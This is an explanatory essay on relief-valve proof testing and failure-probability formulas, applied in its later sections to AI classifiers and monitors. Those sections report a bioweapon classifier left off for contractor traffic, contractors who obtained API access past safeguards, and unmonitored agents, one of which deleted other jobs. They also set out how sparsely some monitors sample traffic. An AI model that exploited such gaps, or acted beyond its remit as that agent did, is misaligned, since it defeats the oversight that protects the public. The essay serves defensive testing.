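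The four late tests are harder to interpret. Three of those valves had corroded, and corrosion gets worse with time. The fourth showed only adhesion, which also affects valves that have never left the shelf, so the delay may have had nothing to do with it. The paper concedes that nobody can know whether punctual tests would have prevented these failures. It would help to know how many valves were just as late and passed. Which failures count as late is also a matter of judgement, because the paper attributes the two cases of mixed-metal corrosion to chance even though those valves were six and eight weeks overdue.

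Stuck valves were much rarer across the whole site. Watson and colleagues analysed 1,447 used valves that the shop tested between 2003 and 2014. Twenty-nine failed at an R of 1.3 or more, and 15 of those were stuck shut, about 1% of all the valves analysed. If the 195 tests belong to this larger set, as their dates suggest, a small group of vulnerable valves accounted for most of the stuck ones.

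The site had meanwhile acted on what it learned by putting soft plastic caps on discharge pipes to keep out rain and insects, encouraging stainless steel washers instead of carbon steel ones, and banning certain models with high failure rates. The share of valves that opened above 1.1 times their set pressure fell from 9.5% before early 2011 to 5.2% afterwards. The share that failed outright fell from 2.3% to 1.2%, but with so few failures the drop could be due to chance. Only valves in air service clearly improved. Comparing two periods cannot show which of the changes helped.

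The latest figures from the site are better still, though for a different kind of valve. *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data* (Bukowski, Goble and Harris, 2021) reports on 271 soft-seat valves of a single model, followed over 15 years. They had one failure in about 9.3 million hours of operation, or roughly one per thousand valve-years. The failure-prone group of 2014 had one stuck-shut result for every 57 valve-years. An owner who used a single average failure rate to schedule tests for both kinds would test one far too often or the other far too rarely.

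The 2021 paper also divides the 15 years into two periods and assigns the site a better safety culture in one than in the other. Its predicted failure rates fit both periods, but one failure in one period and none in the other is too little data to show that safety culture made the difference.

### The valve with the wrong spring

One valve in the 2014 paper passed its test when new in 2001, with an R of 0.94. In 2004 it needed 2.4 times its set pressure to open, and in 2007 it needed 3.2 times. Both times, the next three lifts averaged within 1 psi of the set pressure. There was no corrosion, and the cause looked like ordinary adhesion.

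After the 2007 test, the valve qualified to return to service without being opened. The shop's staff saw from its history that the ratio was rising and recommended taking it apart anyway. They found nothing wrong during the inspection, but while rebuilding the valve they discovered that the manufacturer had fitted the wrong spring.

It is not clear that the spring caused the sticking, because a spring that pressed too hard should have raised the opening pressure on every lift, and only the first was high. Whatever the cause, the test before installation could not have caught the problem, because the new valve opened when it should. The later as-found tests did catch it, but the valve still formally qualified for service, and the staff came to distrust it only after seeing two of these results side by side in the records. A shop that recorded only the last lifts would have returned the valve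 to service each time.

### Whether seven years is too long

*Analysis of Safety Relief Valve Proof Test Data*, a study from the Savannah River Site, estimated that testing valves less often and maintaining them better might avoid $90 million in costs for 3,000 valves over 20 years, or $1,500 per valve per year.

Based on the results from the 319 valves, the site revised its guidelines. Air and gas valves could now go up to seven years between tests if they were protected from the weather and had opened within 10% of their set pressure in their last test. Steam valves could go up to three years. Gross and Harris thought three or four years was possible for small soft-seat valves in liquid service. They wanted each valve's test interval to depend heavily on its last two or three tests.

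Other analysts were more sceptical. The 2018 conference paper *Analysis of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* reports that the data available a decade earlier had not supported intervals longer than four to five years, and that none of the data analysed since then did either. It adds that longer intervals may still be possible and recommends a new data-collection project to find out.

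In a journal article published later the same year, *Analysis of spring operated pressure relief valve proof test data*, Bukowski, Goble and colleagues (2018) reached a more moderate conclusion. They found that certain valves need testing every two to three years, while others can go much longer with only a small added risk. Gross and Harris were co-authors, so by 2018 the site and its critics agreed that the right interval depends on the valve, its design and how the owner maintains it.

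Savannah River still lacked results from valves that had gone seven years between tests. The site's average interval had grown only from three years to about four, according to Watson and colleagues, so most of its evidence came from intervals well below the new limit. This gap is hard to close because failures are rare. If 1% of valves were stuck after four years and 2% after seven, an owner would need results from about 2,300 valves at each interval to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Savannah River has 3,500 valves in total, of many types.

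The 2021 figures do not settle the matter, because they give a failure rate for one reliable model and do not compare intervals. Korean law requires inspections every one to four years. In *Improving pressure relief device (PRD) inspection intervals through critical industrial accident analysis*, Yoo, Nam and colleagues (2025) propose letting industry regulate its own intervals. They studied accidents, visited 65 workplaces and surveyed 117 workplaces and other interested parties. The survey can show that the present rules are burdensome, but plant operators are not neutral judges of how long a valve can safely go between inspections.

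The more cautious approach is to lengthen the interval in steps. DNV's *Pressure safety valves and testing*, guidance from a Norwegian risk-management company, gives the example of a valve serviced every two years. The owner should not move to three years without knowing how the valve performed in as-found tests at two. If it tends to stick at around two years, a three-year interval would leave the equipment unprotected throughout the third year. If it keeps passing at two years, three may be reasonable. The method assumes that the valve tested after three years is still much the same as when it passed after two.

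## How the test interval is calculated

Lengthening the interval in steps, as DNV recommends, shows an owner whether valves still pass after three years, but not how much protection the owner loses between tests or whether the original two-year interval was short enough. Reliability engineers answer both questions with the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), which they estimate from the failure rate and the test interval.

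### The basic formula

Suppose valves of one type work on the day they enter service and then get stuck at a constant rate of *λ* failures per valve per year. After *t* years, the probability that a given valve is stuck is 1 − e^(−*λt*). When *λt* is small, this is about *λt*, so the probability rises almost linearly. At time *T*, a test finds any stuck valve, the shop repairs it, and the probability drops back to zero. Over several test intervals, the graph of this probability has a sawtooth shape.

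Excess pressure could arrive at any point in the interval, so the owner needs the average height of the line. Bukowski and colleagues define PFDavg as this average, the integral of the probability from 0 to *T*, divided by *T*. A straight line that starts at zero and ends at *λT* has an average height of half its end value:

PFDavg ≈ *λT*/2

The failure-prone group of small, low-pressure valves had 13 stuck-shut results in 737.7 valve-years, so the failure rate *λ* is 13/737.7, or about 0.0176 a year. The average interval was 3.8 years, which gives a PFDavg of 0.0176 × 3.8/2, or 3.3%. A cruder calculation gives the same figure, since 13 of 195 tests (6.7%) at the end of the interval found a stuck valve, and half of that is 3.3%.

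Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that PFDavg is also the average fraction of time a device spends in its failed state. For these valves, 3.3% is an average of 12 days a year. Most valves are never stuck, but a valve that fails its test has on average been stuck for half the test interval, or 1.9 years.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts PFDavg into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers 10% down to 1%, SIL 2 covers 1% down to 0.1%, and each further level up to SIL 4 is lower by another factor of ten. Savannah River requires its relief valves to meet at least SIL 1 (Mitchell, Gross and Harris, 2012, *Estimated SIL Levels and Risk Comparisons for Relief Valves as a Function*). The last column below counts only the six failures that Bukowski and colleagues judged random, and excludes the seven they attributed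 to the user.

| Test interval | PFDavg from all 13 failures | PFDavg from the 6 random failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9% (SIL 2) | 0.4% (SIL 2) |
| 3.8 years | 3.3% (SIL 1) | 1.5% (SIL 1) |
| 10 years | 8.8% (SIL 1) | 4.1% (SIL 1) |

To choose an interval, the owner solves the formula for *T*, which is twice the target PFDavg divided by *λ*. Staying below 1%, the boundary of SIL 2, requires a test about every 1.1 years if all 13 failures count, but only every 2.5 years if six do. IEC's minimum requirement is to count only the random failures, assuming that the owner chooses, installs and maintains the valve perfectly. Bukowski and colleagues call it "extremely ill-advised" to justify longer intervals with such a rate. Even at Savannah River, the actual failure rate was about twice the ideal one.

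An owner can lower *λ* instead of *T*. The same paper models a site where better maintenance prevents five of the seven user failures. With a 3.8-year test interval, PFDavg then falls from 3.3% to 2.1%. To get the same result from testing alone, the site would have to test every 2.3 years.

These figures are imprecise. With 13 failures, the 95% confidence interval for *λ* is about 0.009 to 0.030 a year, so PFDavg at 3.8 years could be from 1.8% to 5.7%.

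### What the formula assumes

The formula holds if failures are random and arrive at a constant rate, the valve works when installed, each test reveals every dangerous failure and causes none, and repair is immediate and leaves the valve as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, add that test conditions must match those of a real demand. They call the assumptions about testing and repair unrealistic, but realistic enough in some cases.

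A constant failure rate is a doubtful assumption for anything that corrodes. If the rate rises with age, few valves fail early in the interval, and the average probability of failure is less than half its value at the end of the interval. If the rate rises in proportion to age, the average is a third of the end value. Mitchell and colleagues fitted constant-rate and rising-rate models to 935 used valves from Savannah River, counting a valve as failed if it needed at least 1.3 times its set pressure to open. The constant-rate model gave a PFDavg about 60% higher than the rising-rate model for air, gas and steam valves, and about 110% higher for liquid valves.

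The simple formula overestimates the risk within the range of intervals that the data cover, but it can underestimate the risk beyond that range. Doubling the interval doubles PFDavg if the failure rate is constant, but quadruples it if the rate rises in proportion to age. An owner who fits a constant rate to results from four-year intervals and uses it to justify a ten-year interval may therefore badly underestimate the risk.

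Slow repair raises PFDavg if the plant keeps running in the meantime. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve in a subsea well, with a failure rate of 8 per million hours and a test every six months. Hidden failures contribute 1.8% to PFDavg. Repair takes a month because the owner has to hire a rig, and that month adds almost 0.6%. It would add nothing if the well stayed shut until the valve worked again.

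Demands must also be rare. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below one. Otherwise a real demand will probably reveal the failure before the test does. Mitchell and colleagues put the demand rate at Savannah River at about one per valve per century, so its valves easily meet this condition.

An AI classifier breaks this rule, but as long as nobody notices its misses, *λT*/2 still gives the share of time it is not working. Suppose it stops working for one kind of request once every two years on average, 20 such requests arrive each day, and the developer tests it monthly. PFDavg is then 2.1%, so the classifier misses about 150 requests a year. A relief valve with the same PFDavg that is needed once a century would fail to open on demand about once in 4,800 years. A PFDavg that is acceptable for a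 valve may therefore be far too high for a classifier, even if the classifier fails at a steady rate. Updates to the model make a steady rate doubtful.

### Valves that are stuck from the start

Suppose a fraction *P* of valves are already stuck when they enter service. Those valves are stuck for the whole interval, and only the remaining 1 − *P* can fail later. The formula becomes:

PFDavg ≈ *P* + (1 − *P*)*λT*/2

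Bukowski and colleagues put *P* at about 1% for an owner who installs valves of the failure-prone type without testing them first. PFDavg is then 4.3% with tests every 3.8 years, 1.9% with yearly tests and 1.07% with monthly tests. Even more frequent testing cannot bring it below 1%, so these valves cannot reach SIL 2. *Probability of Initial Failure for Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valves* (Bukowski and Gross, 2011) had already reported that initial failures severely limit the SIL an owner can achieve.

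The 1% floor applies only to the first interval, unless the owner keeps replacing old valves with untested new ones, in which case it applies to every interval. An owner who keeps the same valve will find an initial failure at the first scheduled test. Frequent testing helps because a stuck valve then stays in service for a month rather than four years, but a test before installation would have found the same fault without a shutdown.

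Even that test may miss some early failures. Two of the 13 stuck-shut results came from adhesion in valves that the site had tested on schedule. Because adhesion might take either days or years to form, Bukowski and colleagues calculated the parameters both ways. If the two failures developed gradually, yearly testing gives a PFDavg of 0.9%, which is in the SIL 2 range. If they developed almost at once, *P* is 1% despite the site's tests before installation, *λ* falls to 0.0149, and yearly testing gives a PFDavg of 1.8%, which is in the SIL 1 range. Nobody can tell from the test records how quickly the adhesion formed.

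### Tests that find only some failures

Test coverage, *C*, is the share of dangerous failures that a test would reveal. HSE lists several reasons why coverage falls short of 100%. Some devices, such as rupture disks, would not survive the test. Others are inaccessible while the plant runs, or can't be tested without exposing workers to pressure or toxic material. Sometimes the test method doesn't detect every kind of fault.

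The failures that the test can find last for half a test interval on average. The others remain until the next full overhaul, *L* years after the last one, unless a demand exposes them first:

PFDavg ≈ *CλT*/2 + (1 − *C*)*λL*/2

Rausand and Lundteigen use an example with one failure per million hours, a yearly test with 80% coverage, and an overhaul every ten years. The formula gives a PFDavg of 1.2%, compared with 0.4% for a perfect test. The fifth of failures that the yearly test misses accounts for 71% of the total, because each lasts ten times as long. Because many systems never get a full overhaul, *Safety*, an article on the trade site Automation.com, replaces *L* with the system's whole lifetime, perhaps 15 or 20 years. With 20 years in the same example, PFDavg rises to 2.1%.

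HSE's worked example is about a shutdown valve, which has to close in an emergency. Closing it fully stops production, so the plant does this only every four years. In between, technicians can move the valve part of the way, which shows that it isn't stuck but not that it would close tightly. HSE made up the failure rates for illustration.

| Failure | Rate per year | Found by the partial test? |
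|---|---|---|
| Solenoid (the electrical trigger) fails to release the valve | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve doesn't close fully | 0.001 | No |
| Other unknown failures | 0.006 | No |

With only the four-yearly test, PFDavg is 0.016 × 4/2, or 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months cuts it to 1.5%. Failures that the partial test can find contribute 0.1 percentage points of this, and the rest contribute 1.4. As HSE points out, running the partial test every hour would still leave 1.4%. Similarly, an AI developer who reran the same English prompts every hour would not find a fault that affects only Swahili.

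Partial tests can be used to increase safety or to reduce shutdowns. In HSE's example, the owner could keep the old PFDavg of 3.2% and extend the interval between full tests from four years to almost nine. The owner would then rely heavily on the estimate of coverage, which is hard to verify. Engineers usually estimate coverage from the share of failures of each type and a judgement of how well the test detects that type. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that even a perfect formula cannot compensate for an unrealistic figure. In HSE's example, unknown failures have the highest rate, and nobody can judge with much confidence how well a test detects them.

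Even the overhaul may miss some failures. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a Norwegian method that adds a constant to PFDavg for these failures. Like *P*, this constant sets a minimum PFDavg that no test interval can lower.

Mitchell and colleagues found such a floor for relief valves. Based on test-stand results alone, many of Savannah River's valves reached SIL 2. But a valve may behave differently in the plant, so they followed an API method and assumed that a valve which passes on the stand would have worked in service 98.6% of the time. That leaves a 1.4% chance of failure in service even for a valve that never fails a test, so no valve could reach SIL 2. This conclusion depends on the 98.6% figure, which would be hard to check without creating real overpressure in a plant.

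### Intervals based on risk

PFDavg does not account for the consequences of a valve failing, so it would give the same interval to a valve on an air tank in an empty yard and an equally reliable one on a chlorine tank beside a canteen. Risk-based inspection includes those consequences. Its main guide is API 581, which grew out of a project that refiners and other companies began in 1993 (Kaley, 2025, *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology*). The fourth edition, published in January 2025, left the basic risk calculation unchanged from 2016 (富士, 小林 and 田中, 2025, *リスクベースメンテナンス実施方法API RP581規格改訂第4版と今後の有効活用*).

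An early version of the relief-valve method estimated the risk of leaving a valve in service until each possible test date and compared it with the cost of testing on that date. Reynolds and Thomas (2001), who describe this version in *Predicting Relief Valve Reliability*, credit the wider programme with over $100 million in inspection savings, but acknowledge that valves in apparently similar service differed greatly in reliability and that the data on some kinds of failure were very sketchy.

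Under the 2016 edition, the owner sets a limit on risk and tests the valve when the risk reaches that limit. According to Vysus Group, a consultancy that sells an alternative method, the risk is the product of four numbers: how often excess pressure occurs, the probability that the valve fails to open, the probability that the equipment then gives way, and the cost if it does.

If a valve from the failure-prone group faces one demand a century, and the vessel is certain to burst if the valve is stuck, at a cost of $20 million, the risk after *t* years is 0.01 × 0.0176*t* × $20 million, or about $3,500*t* a year. An owner who accepts a risk of $10,000 a year has to test after about three years, while one who accepts $25,000 can wait more than seven. API's own example uses the same valve and the same two limits, and gives intervals of three and five years. API offers no specific guidance on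 which limit to choose.

The cost of an accident has an equally strong effect. The first owner must test every three or four months if the burst would cost $200 million, but never has to test if it would cost $1 million, because even a permanently stuck valve would then cost only $10,000 a year on average. Vysus Group complains that the method produces impractical intervals at both extremes. It sells a competing product, but the arithmetic supports its complaint.

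Priyanta, Siswantoro and Saifulloh (2018), in *Scheduling Program Analysis of Pressure Relief Device (PRD) According to RBI API*, applied API 581 to relief valves on a gas separator in Indonesia. They measured consequences by the area an accident would affect instead of by cost. The calculated risk reached its limit after more than 11 years, while a national rule required inspection every four years. They suggested that incomplete data might explain the difference.

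The paper's 11-year interval depends almost entirely on the risk of leaks. For one valve, the paper puts the probability of a leak at 0.0143 a year and the affected area at 32.6 square metres. The product is 0.466, almost exactly the total risk it reports. It puts the probability of an accident caused by the valve staying shut at less than one in a billion a year, partly because it assumes that the separator would almost certainly survive the excess pressure. The paper also recommends a visual inspection without a pop test, but a visual inspection alone could not show whether the valve was stuck.

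Vysus Group's alternative replaces the financial limit with a reliability target that someone has to choose, typically 98% for valves critical to safety and 90% for others. If these targets mean a PFDavg of 2% and 10%, valves from the failure-prone group would need tests every 2.3 years if they are critical to safety and every 11 years if they are not. In a pilot at a gas plant, the method used 154 test certificates with three dangerous failures and cut annual maintenance hours by 38%. Three failures are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since a true average anywhere between about one and nine could produce that number by chance.

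The commercial pressure on these choices can be explicit. Attia and Alsulaim (2021), both engineers at Saudi Aramco, list among their aims in *Reliability and Risk Management of Pressure Relief Valves in Oil Refineries* a test interval of at least five years, to match the plant's shutdown cycle. They also look for places that need more protection. The aim is defensible if the owner adds enough protection to make five years safe, but less so if the owner adjusts the inputs to get a five-year result.

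Kaley, who credits risk-based inspection with far fewer leaks over 30 years, wants API to retire the present method and develop a fully quantitative one. Better data and computing would improve the estimates of probability and cost, but would not settle how much risk is acceptable. A fixed four-year rule involves the same judgement, because whoever follows it accepts a different, unstated risk for each valve. When the limit on risk is stated, others can at least dispute it. But the owner who sets it may not bear the whole loss, since workers and neighbours can also be hurt. In Britain, the owner's choice is partly checked by the competent person who approves the written scheme.

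## AI safeguards that are switched off unnoticed, and a test that would find them

Even a carefully chosen test interval protects only the equipment on the schedule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that the company's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on the conversations of one large group of users for eleven months. The company's previous risk report, from February, had not considered that group.

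### Eleven months without a classifier

The users were contractors on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where people talk to a model and judge its answers to provide training data. Anthropic first deployed models with the biological classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers screened none of the traffic from these platforms until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the report at length, roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each.

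The cause was a flag, a setting attached to traffic that controls how the software treats it. Anthropic meant this one for internal use only. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The raw transcripts survived, but nobody could find a harmful conversation without searching them.

A developer can have good reasons for such a switch. Researchers may need to see what a model does without a classifier, and Anthropic also exempts some trusted outside users, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The mistake was to apply the flag to 50,000 contractors whose vetting Anthropic had left to outside vendors, many of which "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". The term appears to mean people with only a basic technical background who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon.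 Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic thinks a person planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026, for instance in red-teaming, where contractors deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

In another failure on the same platforms that spring, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software direct access to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifier to block its answers. Anthropic learned of the misuse in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The classifier gap ended the same month, so investigating the misuse may have led Anthropic to the gap, but The Next Web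 does not report how the company found or closed it.

### What the review of the transcripts can show

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message sent through the platforms during the gap and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes, but no clear misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

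That may well be right, but the red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention. Anthropic says that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker access, and a person in that job can ask for dangerous information without looking suspicious. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts. If a random 30 show no clear misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could still contain it (at 95% confidence). Reading them all would probably have taken a few people a few days.

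It is also unclear how many harmful transcripts Claude Sonnet 5 overlooked. This is the problem of test coverage again, with a model in place of the test stand. Anthropic could measure the coverage by adding known harmful conversations to the transcripts and counting how many the model flags. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would help less. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, they could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was harmful, but that could still leave up to 133,000 harmful exchanges among 133 million.

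Anthropic was more worried about what else it might have missed, and wrote that finding this gap made it think similar undiscovered problems were more likely. That worry seems right, and thezvi (2026) agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document. The commentary also quotes two other failures from the report. In the first, filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured and let them through for several generations of models. Anthropic noticed only while investigating worrying behaviour in a recent model. In the second, an employee's AI agents ran without monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. This was discovered because an agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident.

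Three of these failures came to light through a tip, an unrelated investigation and an accident rather than a scheduled test. Other developers may have similar gaps. Anthropic says it published its own partly so that they would check, but according to The Next Web no rival has published anything comparable.

### Why a shorter test interval would not have been enough

The missing classifier was an initial failure, like a relief valve that is stuck on the day it enters service. It never worked on the contractor platforms, so the probability of failure on demand was 100% from the first exchange. The formula *λT*/2 does not apply, because there was no failure rate *λ* to estimate. Adding the term *P* for devices that are faulty from the start doesn't fix this, because the extended formula is valid only if the first scheduled test finds the fault, and a path missing from the schedule has an effectively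 infinite test interval.

The classifier still worked, since it was screening traffic elsewhere. Some plants have a hand-operated valve between the vessel and the relief valve, so that staff can remove the relief valve while the vessel stays in use. If somebody leaves the hand valve shut, the relief valve cannot protect the vessel, but it will still pass every bench test because the test stand does not include the hand valve. Testing a classifier on a stored collection of harmful and harmless texts is also a bench test, and the results could have been excellent throughout the eleven months.

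An acceptance test, which checks a device before it enters service, would have been simple. Before opening the platforms to contractors, somebody could have logged in as one of them and sent a request that the classifier had to block. If the model had answered, the tester would have found the fault before the first real conversation. Britain's examination of boilers before first use serves the same purpose.

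Even without an acceptance test, repeated checks would have limited the damage if they had covered this path. The gap lasted about 335 days and included 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day.

| Check on this path | Unscreened exchanges if the fault exists from launch | Average if the fault starts later, at a random time |
|---|---|---|
| None for eleven months | 133 million | Depends on when someone notices |
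| Weekly | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| Daily | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Acceptance test before launch | None | No protection |

The middle column assumes that the first check comes one full interval after launch. All the figures assume that each check finds the fault, that someone repairs it at once, and that traffic is spread evenly over the period. If the platforms were growing, a week near the end of the period would have exposed more exchanges than a week at the start.

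Even a weekly check would have cut the exposure by a factor of almost 50, and a daily one by more than 300. Unlike a relief-valve test, a classifier test takes seconds and does not stop production, so a developer has little reason not to run it often.

### A complete list of traffic paths

A traffic path is a route by which requests reach a model, such as the public app, the programming interface for business customers, a cloud company's service, a tool for the developer's own staff or a platform for contractors. Two groups of users on the same platform are on different paths if their traffic carries different flags. The list of paths serves the same purpose as the written scheme of examination. For each path, it should name the models it reaches, the safeguards meant to run and the person responsible. It should also record every exemption, including who approved it, whom it covers and when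 it ends.

Writing this list from memory is risky because people tend to leave out whatever they do not think of as dangerous. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic's first risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It rated the risk as very low, which Anthropic has since corrected to low. If the same people had written this list at the time, they might well have left out the same platforms.

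Starting from the computers that run the models is safer, because every answer comes from one of them. The developer can compare the number of answers that leave those computers with the number that the classifiers have read. If the computers produced 10 million answers on Monday and the classifiers read 9.6 million, 400,000 answers went out unscreened. Some of these may be covered by approved exemptions, and the rest went unscreened because of a fault. The count of answers leaving the computers has to come from a meter that no traffic flag can switch off. In Anthropic's case the flag disabled logging as well as blocking, so a count based on those logs would have missed the same exchanges that the classifiers missed.

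Anthropic already has some of the tools for this. In October 2026 it reported that it had begun signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) while building a prototype that checks which version of a model produced an output. The signing had already revealed one extremely rare, harmless glitch. A developer could add a signature for each classifier that has read an exchange and block any answer that lacks one. If the developer forgot to run a classifier on some path, users there would get no answers and would complain, which is a safe failure.

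Counting blocks separately for each path is cruder but easier. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues found, 400,000 exchanges a day would produce about 200 flags, and probably more on platforms where some people are paid to provoke the model. A day with no flags would be almost impossible by chance. The problem might not have shown up in the company-wide total, because these platforms had never contributed to it, so their missing flags caused no drop.

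Anthropic aims to have complete central records of its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for problems. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Such controls matter because a list of paths goes out of date whenever somebody creates a new tool or copies an old setting. If screening is on by default, and turning it off requires a named person and an end date, an unlisted path is still likely to have its safeguards.

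### An as-found test for a classifier

The tester can use the list to decide where to look. The test can closely follow the bench test for relief valves. The tester stages a demand on the safeguard as it is, in a setting where failure does no harm, and records what happens first.

The test request must be one that the classifier has to block, but the answer must be harmless if the classifier fails. Makers of antivirus software solved a similar problem with the EICAR test file, a short, harmless piece of text that their programs treat as a virus. An AI developer could invent a germ, train the classifier to block every question about it, and have the tester ask what colour its colonies are. If the classifier is off, the model will make up an answer or reply that it has no information about the germ, and either response is harmless.

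A harmless question also helps the tester distinguish the classifier's blocks from refusals the model learned in training. If the tester asks a real question about weapons while the classifier is off, the model may well decline by itself, and the tester could record a pass for a classifier that never ran. The model's training should not stop it from answering a question about the colour of an imaginary germ, so a block has to come from the classifier. If the service does not show which safeguard acted, the tester can check the classifier's records.

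The invented germ shows only that the classifier is connected and working on that path. To find out whether it still recognises real biology, the tester also needs questions from the area it should block, with answers that are already in any textbook. The correct result for these questions depends on the classifier's version. Anthropic retrained the one for Claude Fable 5 to let through many more harmless biology requests than at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic verified that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. The new version may be right to let through a textbook question that the launch version had to block. A tester with an old list would count correct answers as misses, so each question needs an expected result for each version.

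The test requests should follow the same path as a real user's. For the contractor platforms, that means using a login from one of the vendors, with whatever flags the contractors' traffic carries. An engineer who tested from an ordinary customer account during the gap would have seen every request blocked and reported that the safeguard was working. A special account for testers has the same weakness if the software treats it differently from real users' accounts.

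The team that runs the classifier should not know when a test is coming. An engineer who expects one may restart a server or reload a configuration, without meaning to cheat, and clear the fault before anyone has measured it. Similarly, workers who pull a relief valve's lever before sending it to the shop may clear a fault before the shop can measure it. The tester should keep a private record of the time, account and wording of each test request, so that the team can later separate tests from real misuse.

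Only the first result of each test request counts. A large service runs its models on many servers, and one of them may have started without the classifier. If a request reaches that server, the model answers it. If the tester sends the request again to make sure, it will probably reach a server that has the classifier and be blocked, and recording only that second result would hide the fault. The valve in the cooling-water system likewise opened at the right pressure on its second lift.

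Every test should include a few ordinary requests that the service ought to answer. Without them, testers could mistake a broken connection for a perfect classifier, since both leave every forbidden request unanswered. They could make the same mistake if the test account were banned, which is quite likely if it keeps asking about forbidden biology.

The tester should also check that the block appears in the log and that any alert reaches the person responsible for it. The faulty flag at Anthropic switched off both blocking and logging, but another fault might affect only one of them. A classifier that blocks without logging would pass a test that checks only for blocking, but nobody could see that one account had made 400 blocked attempts.

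If the test fails, the team should save the configuration before repairing anything, for the same reason that a valve shop records the first lift before cleaning the disc. Then it has to review the traffic since the path last passed a test. That traffic must still exist, which limits how far apart the tests can be. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, a test every three months could come too late to review most of those conversations, while a weekly test would come before any were deleted. Anthropic could review the contractor transcripts only because they happened to survive for eleven months.

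### How many requests a test needs

A classifier that is off blocks nothing, so one test request that should be blocked is enough to reveal a total outage. If a working classifier blocks 99% of such requests, a single miss could still be chance, but two misses in a row would happen by chance only once in 10,000 pairs. Sending two or three test requests through each path every day would therefore have exposed the gap at Anthropic.

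Partial failures take more test requests to detect. If one server in eleven has lost its classifier and the others still catch 99%, the overall catch rate falls to 90%, and the system would usually still block all of two or three test requests. With 100 requests, the tester should expect about one miss from an intact system and ten from the damaged one, so a sensible alarm threshold lies between those numbers. The table gives the probability of an alarm for that test and for a larger one.

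| True catch rate | 100 requests, alarm at 5 misses | 500 requests, alarm at 12 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 18% | 82% |
| 95% | 56% | More than 99% |
| 90% | 98% | More than 99% |

The smaller test is good at detecting a fall to 90% but poor at detecting a fall to 97%, even though a classifier at 97% lets through three times as many harmful requests as before. No alarm level fixes this, because setting the alarm at three misses would catch the fall to 97% more often but would also set it off for a sound classifier about 8% of the time. The developer has to decide what size of fall matters and then send enough requests to detect it.

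A developer that runs the 100-request test every day on 20 paths would get a false alarm about every two weeks. That is tolerable if the developer immediately runs a second batch of 100 on the same path, since two false alarms in a row there would happen about once in 85,000 tests. If the second batch is clean, the first result should still stay on the record, because the fault may come and go, or someone may have fixed it between the two batches.

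When a classifier blocks every test request, the tester can still estimate an upper limit on its miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of *n* blocks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a value close to 3/*n*, the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. A run of 100 requests without a miss shows only that the miss rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is probably below 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 requests without a miss.

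Collecting 3,000 test results would take years for relief valves, but an AI developer can send that many test requests in a day, or 100 a day for a month. A month of results can be combined only if the classifier and the model behind it stay the same throughout, and they often change.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the requests are independent, which is easy to get wrong. If a tester has a model write ten versions of each of ten questions, and the classifier tends to treat all versions of a question alike, the 100 requests carry little more information than the original ten. Ten clean results are compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%. A better set varies the topic, language and length, and the tester should replace part of it regularly. Otherwise engineers may gradually adjust the classifier to that set, and it would keep passing while getting worse on other requests.

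### Monitors that read only a sample

The same arithmetic is a problem for monitors that check only a sample of traffic, as many do. Thezvi quotes figures for how much of its staff's AI use Anthropic monitors automatically. One monitor checks a quarter of the exchanges in which the most common coding agents might take an action with real consequences. The share is 0.2% for some other internal traffic that involves software tools, and a further 0.02% of all traffic is checked, though not consistently.

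If a tester stages one forbidden action in the first group and no alarm follows, the most likely explanation is that the monitor never read it. The tester must stage 11 actions for a 95% chance that the monitor reads at least one. At 0.2% coverage the number is about 1,500, and at 0.02% about 15,000. Testing the whole chain this way is reasonable for the first group but wasteful for the others. For those, the tester can feed staged actions directly to the monitor and check separately that the sampling software picks out one exchange in 500.

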